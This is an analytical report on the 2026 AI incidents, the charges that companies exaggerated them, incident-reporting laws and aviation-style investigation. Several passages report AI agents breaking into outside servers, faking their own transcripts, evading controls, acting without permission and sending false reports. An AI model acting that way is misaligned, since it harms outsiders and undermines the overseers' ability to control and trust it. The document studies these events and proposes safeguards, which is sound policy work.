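In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months, publicly resigned and warned that AI could soon escape human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed at least one of its proposals. Critics began to argue that the two companies had exaggerated the summer's incidents to get rules that suited them.

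The *New York Post* made the most specific version of this charge in an investigation summarised in *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?* (Hussain, 2026). Citing industry insiders, the newspaper reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had oversold the incidents to press the administration into keeping out future competitors. *AI Experts Say That the 'Rogue AI' Scare Was Overblown* (Bolt, 2026) repeated the charge on the conservative site Townhall.

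Abhi Kumar, a co-founder of a voice AI company and one of the insiders Hussain names, thought the Hugging Face episode looked more like a badly secured test than a machine waking up. That reading is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of what OpenAI's executives intended. It also makes OpenAI look careless, which is an odd impression for a company to create on purpose. Hussain's summary contains no record of the people involved discussing their aims, such as Harold Brown's stolen letters or Enron's tapes.

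Hussain also argues that the disclosures came so close together that they look like a planned publicity campaign, but the order of events suggests otherwise. Hugging Face, the victim, made the first announcement, so OpenAI could not have chosen its date. Anthropic's disclosure came two weeks later because OpenAI's had prompted the company to search its records. The next came from a British government body that had to admit its own test had gone wrong. A planned campaign would have needed all four organizations to cooperate.

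Other critics made different accusations, not all of them consistent with each other. Stoller argues in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026) that the immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how to govern it. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as military uses of AI (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026).

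John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, suspects that OpenAI's account of its rogue hacker AI is aimed at investors. *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI has done this before. In 2019 it said that its GPT-2 model was too dangerous to release, and a $1 billion investment from Microsoft followed. OpenAI released the full model that November without any disaster, so the precedent is a fair reason for suspicion. But in 2019 OpenAI was warning about what might happen, whereas in 2026 another company had already found the intruders on its servers.

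Some of the harshest critics accept that some of the concern is real. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, calls extinction claims unsubstantiated but thinks worry about automated hacking is "broadly authentic". The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* (2026) treats the Hugging Face incident as real and concerning, though very different from an attack on critical infrastructure.

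The people dismissing the danger also have interests. Jensen Huang, who called the doomsday talk theatrics, runs Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. David Sacks, who blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex", is a venture capitalist and advises President Trump. Having an interest is a weak reason to think someone is wrong, whether they dismiss the danger or warn of it.

### Alexander's reply

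The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gave the fullest defence of the companies' sincerity in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, arguing that people with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award with LeCun, campaign about the danger. Others made large personal sacrifices to leave the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

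Alexander's second argument is that the leaders held these views before they had anything to sell. Amodei took part in a long discussion of the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, before either company existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was already saying he hoped competing AI organisations would cooperate on safety. Alexander also thinks the schemes critics describe would be "incredibly dumb" as corporate plots.

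This is strong evidence against the idea that the companies made up the fear of AI to help their share prices. It is much weaker evidence about whether they exaggerated the incidents, because the survey predates the incidents by two years and someone who sincerely expects a catastrophe may be especially quick to see signs of one in an ambiguous event. Brown, for example, probably believed that alternating current was a menace, but he still inflated its death toll.

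Amodei's long record can also support the critics. Albert Burleson had long wanted government control of the telephones and used the First World War to get it. Amodei has wanted AI companies to coordinate since 2017, and he may similarly be using a break-in in 2026 to argue for it. That would be opportunistic only if the break-in does not call for coordination, so the case for coordination needs examining.

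### What the companies asked for, and what it would cost them

Both chief executives want the government to regulate the most advanced models and have outsiders test them before release. OpenAI says independent auditors should check the companies even if the government won't do this. Kahn reports that Anthropic has also asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for AI companies to slow down together. OpenAI told reporters it had discussed a pause with Anthropic and Google.

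Compulsory testing could favour large companies. If an audit costs $10 million, a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the audit, while one with $50 million would spend 20%. Developers of open models may have no revenue at all. But legislators can avoid most of this problem by applying the rule only to the largest developers, and then the companies asking for it would bear nearly all of the cost. The version these companies lobbied for would be better evidence of their motives than anything they say about danger, but a general request for testing isn't enough to tell which version that would be.

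A joint slowdown raises more suspicion. A company that pauses alone loses customers to its rivals, but if everyone pauses, the leaders keep their lead and save money on training. Competition law restricts such agreements for good reason, which is presumably why Anthropic said "lawful". But a company would also want a joint pause if it believed the technology was dangerous and that stopping alone would achieve nothing, so we can't infer its motive from the proposal alone.

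Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside the companies, which Altman agreed to, is easier to interpret. Evaluators with access to company records could expose an exaggerated incident, so a company planning to exaggerate would be unwise to invite them. The invitation counts less in a company's favour if the company chooses the evaluators' questions, as OpenAI did for METR.

The incidents have already had some downsides for the companies. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence where it needed several. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the Associated Press reported that the warnings let them pose as cautious market leaders just when they needed capital.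 Some investors may indeed conclude that a dangerous product must be a powerful one, but others will see that a company took a week to notice its own models attacking somebody.

If AI companies were exaggerating incidents to achieve regulatory capture, they had gained little by the autumn. Trump called the talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX", and his administration was reportedly urging other countries not to create new AI regulators. Legislators have cited the incidents in bills, but the most concrete federal response was an October reporting requirement for the companies themselves.

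### What officials stand to gain

The White House's statement about Anthropic came from the Super Intelligence Force, a new unit Trump had set up to oversee AI. Its leaders wrote that the incident "underscores precisely why" he had created it. They also announced that reporting incidents and repairing the damage was now "not optional" for companies, but they named no penalty. A few weeks earlier, Trump had been dismissing the risks as a hoax. The administration benefits when a small alarm justifies its new unit, but it also benefits from playing down a larger alarm that might slow the industry.

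Some officials also had a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk, and a federal judge ruled in the summer that this was unlawful and that the Pentagon had sought to retaliate. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, is one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. The dispute may have had nothing to do with the statement's wording, but it gave officials a reason to use a phrase as harsh as "fraudulent use of government systems" for bogus visa forms.

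An earlier claim about Claude grew in a similar way. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. An unnamed official later told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*).

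The government had also agreed to the test. That fact was omitted as the quotation spread online, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Warner was arguing for faster pre-release testing of models, so the stronger wording helped his case. It is unclear whether Warner or Rudd supplied that wording. The NSA declined to comment, and the public cannot see the test results, much as it could not see the files behind the 54 "plots".

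### Reasons to keep quiet

Companies also have good reasons to hide incidents. Anthropic faced a public rebuke and a demand that it compensate for any harm because it disclosed its incidents. If it had stayed silent, it would probably have faced no consequences for some time, because two of the organisations that Claude broke into in the first group of cases did not know about the break-ins.

The record suggests that companies also find few incidents unless something prompts them to look. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warning signs for weeks before the attack and missed or failed to act on several. Anthropic searched its test runs only after OpenAI's announcement. One of Anthropic's models submitted a visa application in May, and the company found out in late September.

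A company might therefore exaggerate the incidents it announces while concealing others, so that the public still underestimates how many there are. Anthropic's treatment of its own risk rating shows how hard it can be to tell caution from exaggeration. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised the rating after the disclosures, while writing that its arguments "likely still support" the lowest one. A critic could say the increase was for show, but Anthropic itself published that qualification, which makes the increase less alarming, and keeping the old rating would have looked complacent.

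### What was real and what was overstated

| Event | Did it happen? | Was its meaning overstated? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Probably, though the public evidence is mostly Anthropic's word | Its speed was, until Anthropic corrected it; nobody outside can check Claude's share of the work |
| AI in 80% of ransomware attacks, 2025 | The attacks did; the link to AI had little support | Yes, badly |
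| Mythos and classified systems, June 2026 | The test did | Probably, if finding flaws became "broke into" |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes, and the victim confirmed it | By some commentators; OpenAI at first left out the worst parts |
| Claude's break-ins during tests, disclosed July 2026 | Yes, by Anthropic's own admission | Little sign of it |
| UK test, July 2026 | Yes, and both the tester and the developer say so | Little sign of it, since the replay weakened the innocent explanation |
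| Government websites, disclosed October 2026 | Yes, and some of the agencies confirmed it | Probably by the White House; Anthropic may have understated it |

None of the 2026 incidents looks like a manufactured crisis. Calling one manufactured would require evidence that somebody at OpenAI or Anthropic wanted the models to escape, or let them, and the evidence suggests carelessness instead. The late-May warning at OpenAI comes closest, because a team saw part of the problem and the company kept testing. But the people running the July response apparently did not understand what that team had seen, and nobody has produced a message suggesting that anyone hoped for a break-in.

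The charge of amplification is stronger, though it fits the companies less well than the critics suppose. The clearest overstatements of 2026 came from a senator, the White House and commentators. The companies are most open to the charge when they argue from these incidents that humanity's survival is at risk. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that models can get around weak controls, work together without permission and harm outsiders without being told to. People who fear a loss of control had predicted such behaviour, so the attack should make their view somewhat more credible. It does not show how likely extinction is, and Amodei and Altman would need other arguments for that.

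## What would make AI incident reports hard to exaggerate?

Most of what the public knows about the AI incidents of 2026 came from the companies whose models caused them. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or exceeded its permitted limits in a way that could have. So far, companies have largely chosen when to disclose incidents and how much to reveal. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that after one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, the company waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

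Legislators are replacing this discretion with duties to report, which mainly address the failure to disclose incidents. A company can meet every deadline and still make an event sound worse than it was, and the agency that receives the report can exaggerate the event too.

### What the rules require now

As of early December 2026, California and the European Union have binding rules in force. New York's law and a similar one in Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. The federal government has made demands, but no statute requires companies to meet them. The state laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. In California, a company qualifies if it trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

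| Rule and status | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents" | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Essentially the same incidents | State authorities | 72 hours | Yearly report from a state oversight office |
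| EU AI Act, in force | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Serious incidents" | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | No publication required |
| White House demand, October 2026, no statute | AI companies | Incidents involving their models | The Super Intelligence Force | Immediately | Nothing promised |
| Federal technical guidance, October 2026, voluntary | Developers training or testing AI agents | Control incidents and near misses | Three federal agencies | Developer's choice | Nothing promised |
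| White House advice to agencies, November 2026 | Companies that choose to report | Critical incidents | Federal agencies | Company's choice | Nothing promised |

California defines critical safety incidents narrowly. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, lists four kinds. Three require that somebody has already died or been hurt, or that damage has passed $1 billion. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to bring out such deception, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk."

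The Hugging Face break-in arguably did not qualify. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked it against each condition of the fourth category. OpenAI's models may have deceived the company, and the test was not designed to make them attack a real business. But nobody was injured and the financial harm was limited, so it is hard to show that the incident made a catastrophe materially more likely. New York and Illinois use the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape by an AI system so far has clearly met it.

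The European rule has a similar gap. Its definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators wrote the definition for finished AI products, and that "property" seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission reads the term to include serious cybersecurity breaches, but its reading does not bind companies or courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack anyway, and the AI Office found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. OpenAI did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded a registry for the Ruby programming language with software packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords.

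In Washington, the Super Intelligence Force described the reporting it demanded on 9 October as a national security obligation, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The task force held its first formal meeting six days later. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting put Emil Michael in charge of building a reporting system but did not discuss new laws or rules. Calling the October demand "mandatory" therefore overstates its legal force.

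The task force took a gentler approach at a meeting on 12 November. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website, reports that the task force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that report critical incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying Reuters, describes the same meeting as partly about getting banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. So it is unclear whether the advice would mainly protect AI developers or the victims of attacks.

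California may soon go much further. Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered officials to recommend changes to SB 53, including a definition that covers losses of control like the one at OpenAI. On 18 November the state presented *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The report recommends widening the range of reportable incidents, bringing in expert advisers and cutting the ordinary deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. The legislature would have to change the deadline because it is set by statute. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would set a 72-hour federal deadline, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

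A shorter reporting deadline does little when the company has not noticed the incident. Anthropic's model sent its false tip to Philadelphia's police in July, but the company didn't detect it until late September and told the police in early October. Nearly all of the delay came before any deadline would have started. LawAI recommends a separate duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

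### Where exaggeration could enter

As a side effect, the narrow state definition pushes cautious companies toward alarming language. To report a deceptive model that has hurt nobody, a company must explain why the event qualifies, including how it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A company that wants to report a worrying but harmless event must either describe it in those terms or report it outside the process the law sets up.

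Broad definitions cause the opposite problem by grouping very different incidents together. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes the federal technical guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not outsiders are affected. Under this definition, an official could put Anthropic's visa applications and the attack on Hugging Face in the same category and announce that the government had recorded two control incidents. The guidance does exclude cases where an attacker's instructions were the primary cause, as in the 2025 espionage campaign.

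*AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes instead to define an incident as any event that weakens a claim on which a model's safety depends. The developer would write down these claims before using the model, such as "this model cannot reach the internet during tests". Readers could then compare an event with a claim written before anyone had a reason to exaggerate or downplay it. A developer could still keep its incident count low by claiming very little, so someone outside the company would have to approve the claims.

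Counts can mislead even when every incident is real. Suppose developers run AI agents a million times in one year and have 10 incidents, then run them 10 million times the next year and have 30. A minister can truthfully announce that incidents have tripled, even though the rate has fallen from 10 per million runs to 3. When Anthropic disclosed Claude's break-ins in July, it also gave the number of test runs it had reviewed. That is better than a count alone, but the most useful denominator would be the number of runs with a working connection to the outside world.

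Reported incidents will almost certainly rise in 2027 regardless of how the models behave, because two more state laws take effect in January. California's yearly summary must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" but need not include the amount of use or testing. The state also accepts reports from the public, which can accumulate quickly, as they did with the New Jersey drone sightings.

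Companies also control nearly all the evidence. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws require reports but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the developer must keep. A California report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the model was in internal use. That is not enough information to check whether the description is accurate.

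First reports are the least reliable, and California's proposed 48-hour deadline would produce more of them. The false report of a cyberattack on the Illinois water pump came out two days after the repairman checked the logs, so it would have met that deadline, and correcting it took nearly two more weeks. Under SB 53, a developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended report but doesn't have to, so an early mistake can go uncorrected.

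The last chance to exaggerate an incident comes when the state summarises the reports. SB 53 reports are exempt from California's public records law, so most people will know them only through what the state chooses to write. The state's November proposals also include authority to shut models down. An office that summarises secret incidents while its government seeks or holds that power has roughly the same conflict of interest as the NSA had in 2013, when it described 54 classified cases to defend its own programme. The Super Intelligence Force has this conflict at federal level, because it wants to receive the reports and has already used one to justify its existence.

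### Does California's ban on misleading statements cover overstatement?

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. The wording does not limit the ban to statements that understate the risk. A company would break the law if it announced that its model had nearly caused a mass-casualty attack when it knew this was false, just as it would if it hid such an event.

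But most of the exaggerations in this history would escape it:

- It applies only to frontier developers. Senators, agencies, consultants and newspapers can say what they like, and they made the clearest overstatements of 2026.
- It applies to the developer's own models. A company that exaggerated the danger of a rival's model, as Edison's side did with Westinghouse's current, would be outside the ban.
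- It applies to catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Inflating the number of small break-ins would usually not count.

Statements made in good faith are also exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances. A researcher who sincerely believes a wild claim but has not checked it may fail the reasonableness requirement. A prediction that AI could one day cause extinction, though, would be very hard to prove false, and a court would probably treat it as an honest opinion.

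The ban's penalty is small. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue face a fine. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of such a developer's yearly revenue. The ban does give an employee or an attorney general a legal reason to challenge an inflated claim, but it is a weak deterrent to a company that expects an alarm to shut out its competitors.

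### The crash investigator and the regulator

Aviation faced the problem of self-interested investigators early. In May 1935 an airliner crashed in Missouri and killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The Bureau of Air Commerce, which regulated airlines and also ran the radio beacons that pilots steered by, investigated and put much of the blame on the airline. A Senate committee then blamed the bureau's own navigation aids. After trying several other arrangements, Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) inside the Department of Transportation in 1967. In 1975 it made the board fully independent of the department and of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying.

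NTSB investigators go to the crash site and take custody of the flight recorders. The airline, the manufacturer and the unions can join the investigation as "parties" because they know the aircraft, but their lawyers and insurers may not. Parties must let the board release information. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from an investigation of a fatal car crash because the company had been publishing its own account. The board usually issues a preliminary report after about a month that gives facts but no cause. The final report, which gives a probable cause, often takes one to two years, and board members who disagree with it can attach a dissent.

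The board can only make recommendations, which the Department of Transportation has to answer within 90 days. It can't ground an aircraft, fine an airline or write a rule, so finding a bigger danger brings it no new authority over the industry. That removes much of the incentive to exaggerate, though an investigator can still want a larger budget or a famous case.

The separation can also leave a real danger unfixed. After a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario in June 1972, the NTSB recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor within weeks. The FAA let the manufacturer handle the door under an informal agreement and did not order the fix. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. An investigator with power over the manufacturer might have saved them. The separation protects against false alarms partly by making it easier to ignore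 any alarm, including a true one, unless the regulator has to explain its refusals in public and somebody follows them up.

### NASA's confidential reports

Aviation's other model addresses the failure to share safety information. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

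The United flight was a near miss, an incident that could have caused harm but did not. The FAA began collecting reports of near misses in 1975, and found that pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 it asked NASA to collect the reports instead, since NASA had technical expertise and no power over pilots.

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who has made or seen a mistake sends NASA a form with their name on a detachable strip. Analysts read the report and may call the sender for details. They then stamp the strip, send it back as proof of filing, and remove anything else that could identify the person or the airline. The report goes into a public database, and NASA sends out an alert if the hazard is urgent.

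The FAA has agreed not to use these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation some other way, it still records the violation but waives the fine or suspension, as long as the person filed a report within ten days, did not act deliberately and had not broken the rules in the previous five years. NASA has received about two million reports on these terms.

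NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System does not check that most of the reports it receives are true. NASA warns users that the reports are voluntary and cannot show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported. The system is good at finding hazards but offers little protection against exaggeration. That matters less here because a pilot gains nothing from making an ordinary mistake sound worse.

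### What transfers to AI

Separating the investigator from the regulator transfers best to AI. A body with access to developers' records but no power to license, fine or shut them down could report on an incident without gaining from its conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute comes close because it tests models but does not regulate them, though it has had to investigate one of its own tests. The practice of publishing facts first and causes later could also transfer.

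Everyone can see that an aircraft has crashed, but some victims of Claude's break-ins noticed nothing, so someone investigating AI incidents would often depend on the developer to report them. Flight recorders also work regardless of what the pilot wants, whereas some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident faked their own transcripts, according to LawAI. An investigator therefore could not trust a log that the model was able to write to.

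NASA can keep pilots' reports anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and readers would recognize OpenAI in a report on the Hugging Face attack even if its name were removed. A confidential channel would work better for the companies' employees, who are more numerous and, like pilots, have careers to lose. Publishing can also be riskier than in aviation, because a full description of an AI attack may help someone repeat it. The NTSB's handling of cockpit voice recordings suggests a partial solution. The law forbids the agency to release the recordings, so it publishes transcripts of the relevant parts.

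Timing is another difficulty, because a report that takes two years would describe a model that the developer had since replaced several times. But investigators can run the same model again to see what happens, which they cannot do with an aircraft crash.

### Safeguards, and what each would cost

Developers would first need to preserve their logs, because every other check depends on them. The FBI had no data to support its counterfeiting estimate, and OpenAI failed to keep some of its agents' logs from the Hugging Face attack. LawAI wants developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. SB 53 already has a five-year rule, but it covers only the unredacted versions of documents that companies publish.

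Keeping the logs is not enough if the company can edit them. The federal guidance recommends tamper-resistant logs. In one common design, a computer calculates a short fingerprint of each entry together with the previous entry's fingerprint, so changing an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. If the company sends the latest fingerprint to an outsider every day, it cannot quietly rewrite last month's events, and the outsider never has to see the logs. This does not prove that the original entries were true or complete. The logs would also be expensive to store, full of customers' private data and attractive to thieves.

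Reports should also state how confident investigators are in each claim. The reports behind the Tonkin resolution and the Illinois pump scare both presented guesses as facts. A graded version of the Illinois report might have said that the logs confirmed a login from a Russian address, but that nobody had checked whether an intruder had stolen the password or broken the pump. Anyone reading that would have wanted to call the contractor. Grading claims takes little effort, but people often drop the grades when they repeat a claim. Grading can also encourage harmful inaction, because officials who want to do nothing can cite "low confidence" as their reason.

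Independent reproduction can catch errors like the FBI's inflated phone count, which stood until somebody counted again. For an AI incident, outsiders would run the same model with the same instructions and tools, as the UK institute did when it replayed its July test. If a model attacks in 1 percent of runs, the chance of seeing no attack in 100 runs is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Investigators would need about 300 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. A few replays without an attack are therefore very weak evidence that a company exaggerated. A model may also behave better because it recognises the replay as a test. Thorough reproduction could take weeks and a lot of computing power, and it requires giving outsiders access to dangerous unreleased models.

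Harold Brown's campaign shows why interests should be disclosed, because readers would have judged his circulars differently had they known how much Edison's company was helping him. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, shows how simple disclosure can be. It discloses in its notes that one contributor has since moved to Anthropic, an adviser has moved to OpenAI, and another contributor now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Agencies should have to make the same kind of disclosure and list any pending bill that would enlarge their powers. The drawback is that readers may use the list as an excuse to dismiss a sound warning, when they should treat it only as a reason to check the evidence.

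Corrections need to reach the people who relied on the mistake. Attorney General Jeff Sessions repeated the FBI's phone figure after the bureau had discovered the error. SB 53 could require amended reports instead of only allowing them, and the state could send each correction to every official and legislator who received the original. The European code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily, comes closer to requiring corrections. It calls for a first report within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. More paperwork during an emergency takes engineers away from fixing it, and a company that must publicize its errors may put less in its first report. Even a correction that reaches everyone may have no effect, as with the campus file-sharing rule.

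The most damaging failure was that sound doubts did not reach the people who needed them in a form that could influence them. Some analysts did not think the supposed Tonkin attack order was an order to attack, and government experts doubted the story about Iraq's aluminium tubes. Protected dissent would help with this. An AI incident report should have a section where anyone who worked on the report can record a different reading, and that section should be circulated with the summary.

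SB 53's whistleblower rules only partly protect employees who report exaggeration. They cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer outside that group would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The rules also cover only reports of a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act. An eligible employee who thought the company was overstating catastrophic risk could therefore be protected, because a misleading statement about that risk is a breach, but one who thought it was exaggerating a minor break-in probably would not be. Wider protection would bring some mistaken or malicious complaints and make leaks of security details more likely.

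### Would strict proof silence early warnings?

These checks could make matters worse. A company that has to reproduce an attack before reporting it will report late, and an employee who fears being wrong may say nothing. The FAA's experience in 1975 suggests that the fear is realistic. If the attack is still going on, a late report can do much more harm than an exaggerated one.

The standard of proof should depend on what the report is for. A company should need only a reasonable suspicion to send a first notice. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where a quick report would interfere with stopping an incident, the law could require a simple notice at first and a thorough account once the incident is over. The notice would let the government warn other companies and order the developer to preserve evidence. A 48-hour deadline is reasonable for this notice but makes very little sense for conclusions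 about cause. Anyone who wanted to cite the incident as grounds for a new power would have to wait until the full account had been checked.

Fear of lawsuits would still discourage candid reports. Hoefer points out that a report showing what failed and what engineers knew at the time is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Companies will let their lawyers write the reports if every admission can be used against them. Under the European code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI raises the possibility of going further, with an aviation-style safe harbour that would protect companies from sanctions for incidents they report.

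Full immunity would go too far. Hugging Face did nothing wrong, and it should not lose a claim against OpenAI just because OpenAI reported the incident. A careless developer could also report everything, important or not, to get protection, which would inflate the counts. Even the FAA's bargain doesn't offer full immunity, since it excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations.

A narrower protection could follow the rule for NTSB reports. A plaintiff can't use the board's report of probable cause in a lawsuit for damages, but can use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI would keep a company's own analysis of its mistakes out of court while leaving victims free to sue using the logs and their own records. Regulators could also waive or reduce fines for honest mistakes that companies report promptly. A company should lose both protections if it knowingly exaggerated or understated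 the incident, since they would otherwise cover exaggerated reports as well as candid ones.

Limited liability might not lead to many more reports. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their worst incidents of 2026 without it, and several of those disclosures were delayed because nobody at the company had noticed the incident. The protection would probably matter most for near misses, which a company can hide more easily because there is no victim to complain.

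## What emergency powers over AI exist or are proposed?

Congress has not passed a law that lets officials order an AI model shut down. But four older emergency laws, written for wars, foreign crises and factories, give the president powers that could apply to AI.

| Law | Who triggers it | What that person must find | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act, 1976 | The president | A national emergency, which the Act does not define | Nothing by itself; it gives access to powers in other statutes |
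| International Emergency Economic Powers Act, 1977 | The president, after declaring a national emergency | An "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad | Blocking transactions and property in which a foreign country or person has an interest |
| Defense Production Act, 1950 | The president, or an official acting for the president | Usually that the step is necessary or appropriate for national defence; no declared emergency | Putting government orders first, allocating materials and services, demanding information |
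| Communications Act, section 706, 1934 | The president, by proclamation | For radio, war, public peril, disaster or another national emergency; for wires, war or a threat of war | Closing stations and wire facilities, or using them in return for compensation |

### What the four laws could do to AI

A president who declares an emergency under the National Emergencies Act must name which of more than a hundred other statutes the government will use. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which takes only a notice. The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025. Congress originally kept the right to end an emergency by itself, but after a 1983 Supreme Court decision undermined that arrangement, it switched to joint resolutions, which the president can veto.

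Senators have no power to declare a national emergency, so Bernie Sanders changed no law when he declared one over AI on 2 December 2026. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) explains that no vote followed his speech, and that his bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence had not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September. Even a president's declaration could have paused AI development only if another statute granted that power. Sanders was in effect asking Congress to legislate, and he plans to reintroduce the bill in January, when Democrats will control both houses. He cited the possible loss of many millions of jobs, which is a serious danger but probably slow enough for ordinary legislation to address.

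The economic powers act applies most easily to foreign AI. A president could use it to stop American firms from paying a Chinese developer, for example. But the act exempts "informational materials", and judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok in 2020. It is much harder to use the act against an American company's model with American users, because both the threat and the property must have a foreign connection.

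Governments can also use old emergency declarations for new purposes. In 2015 President Obama declared an emergency over foreign hacking. In January 2024 the Commerce Department relied on that declaration to propose requiring American cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers and report those training powerful AI models. Such models could help hackers, but few people in 2015 could have expected the declaration to be used this way.

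Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the economic powers act to put tariffs on imports from most countries. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act's power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. The Court did not decide whether the emergencies were real. Judges may therefore stop a president who stretches the act's wording to cover American AI companies, but they are less likely to question whether the danger is real when a president uses a power that the act plainly grants. By the time of the ruling, about a year after the first of these tariffs, the government had collected well over $100 billion from them.

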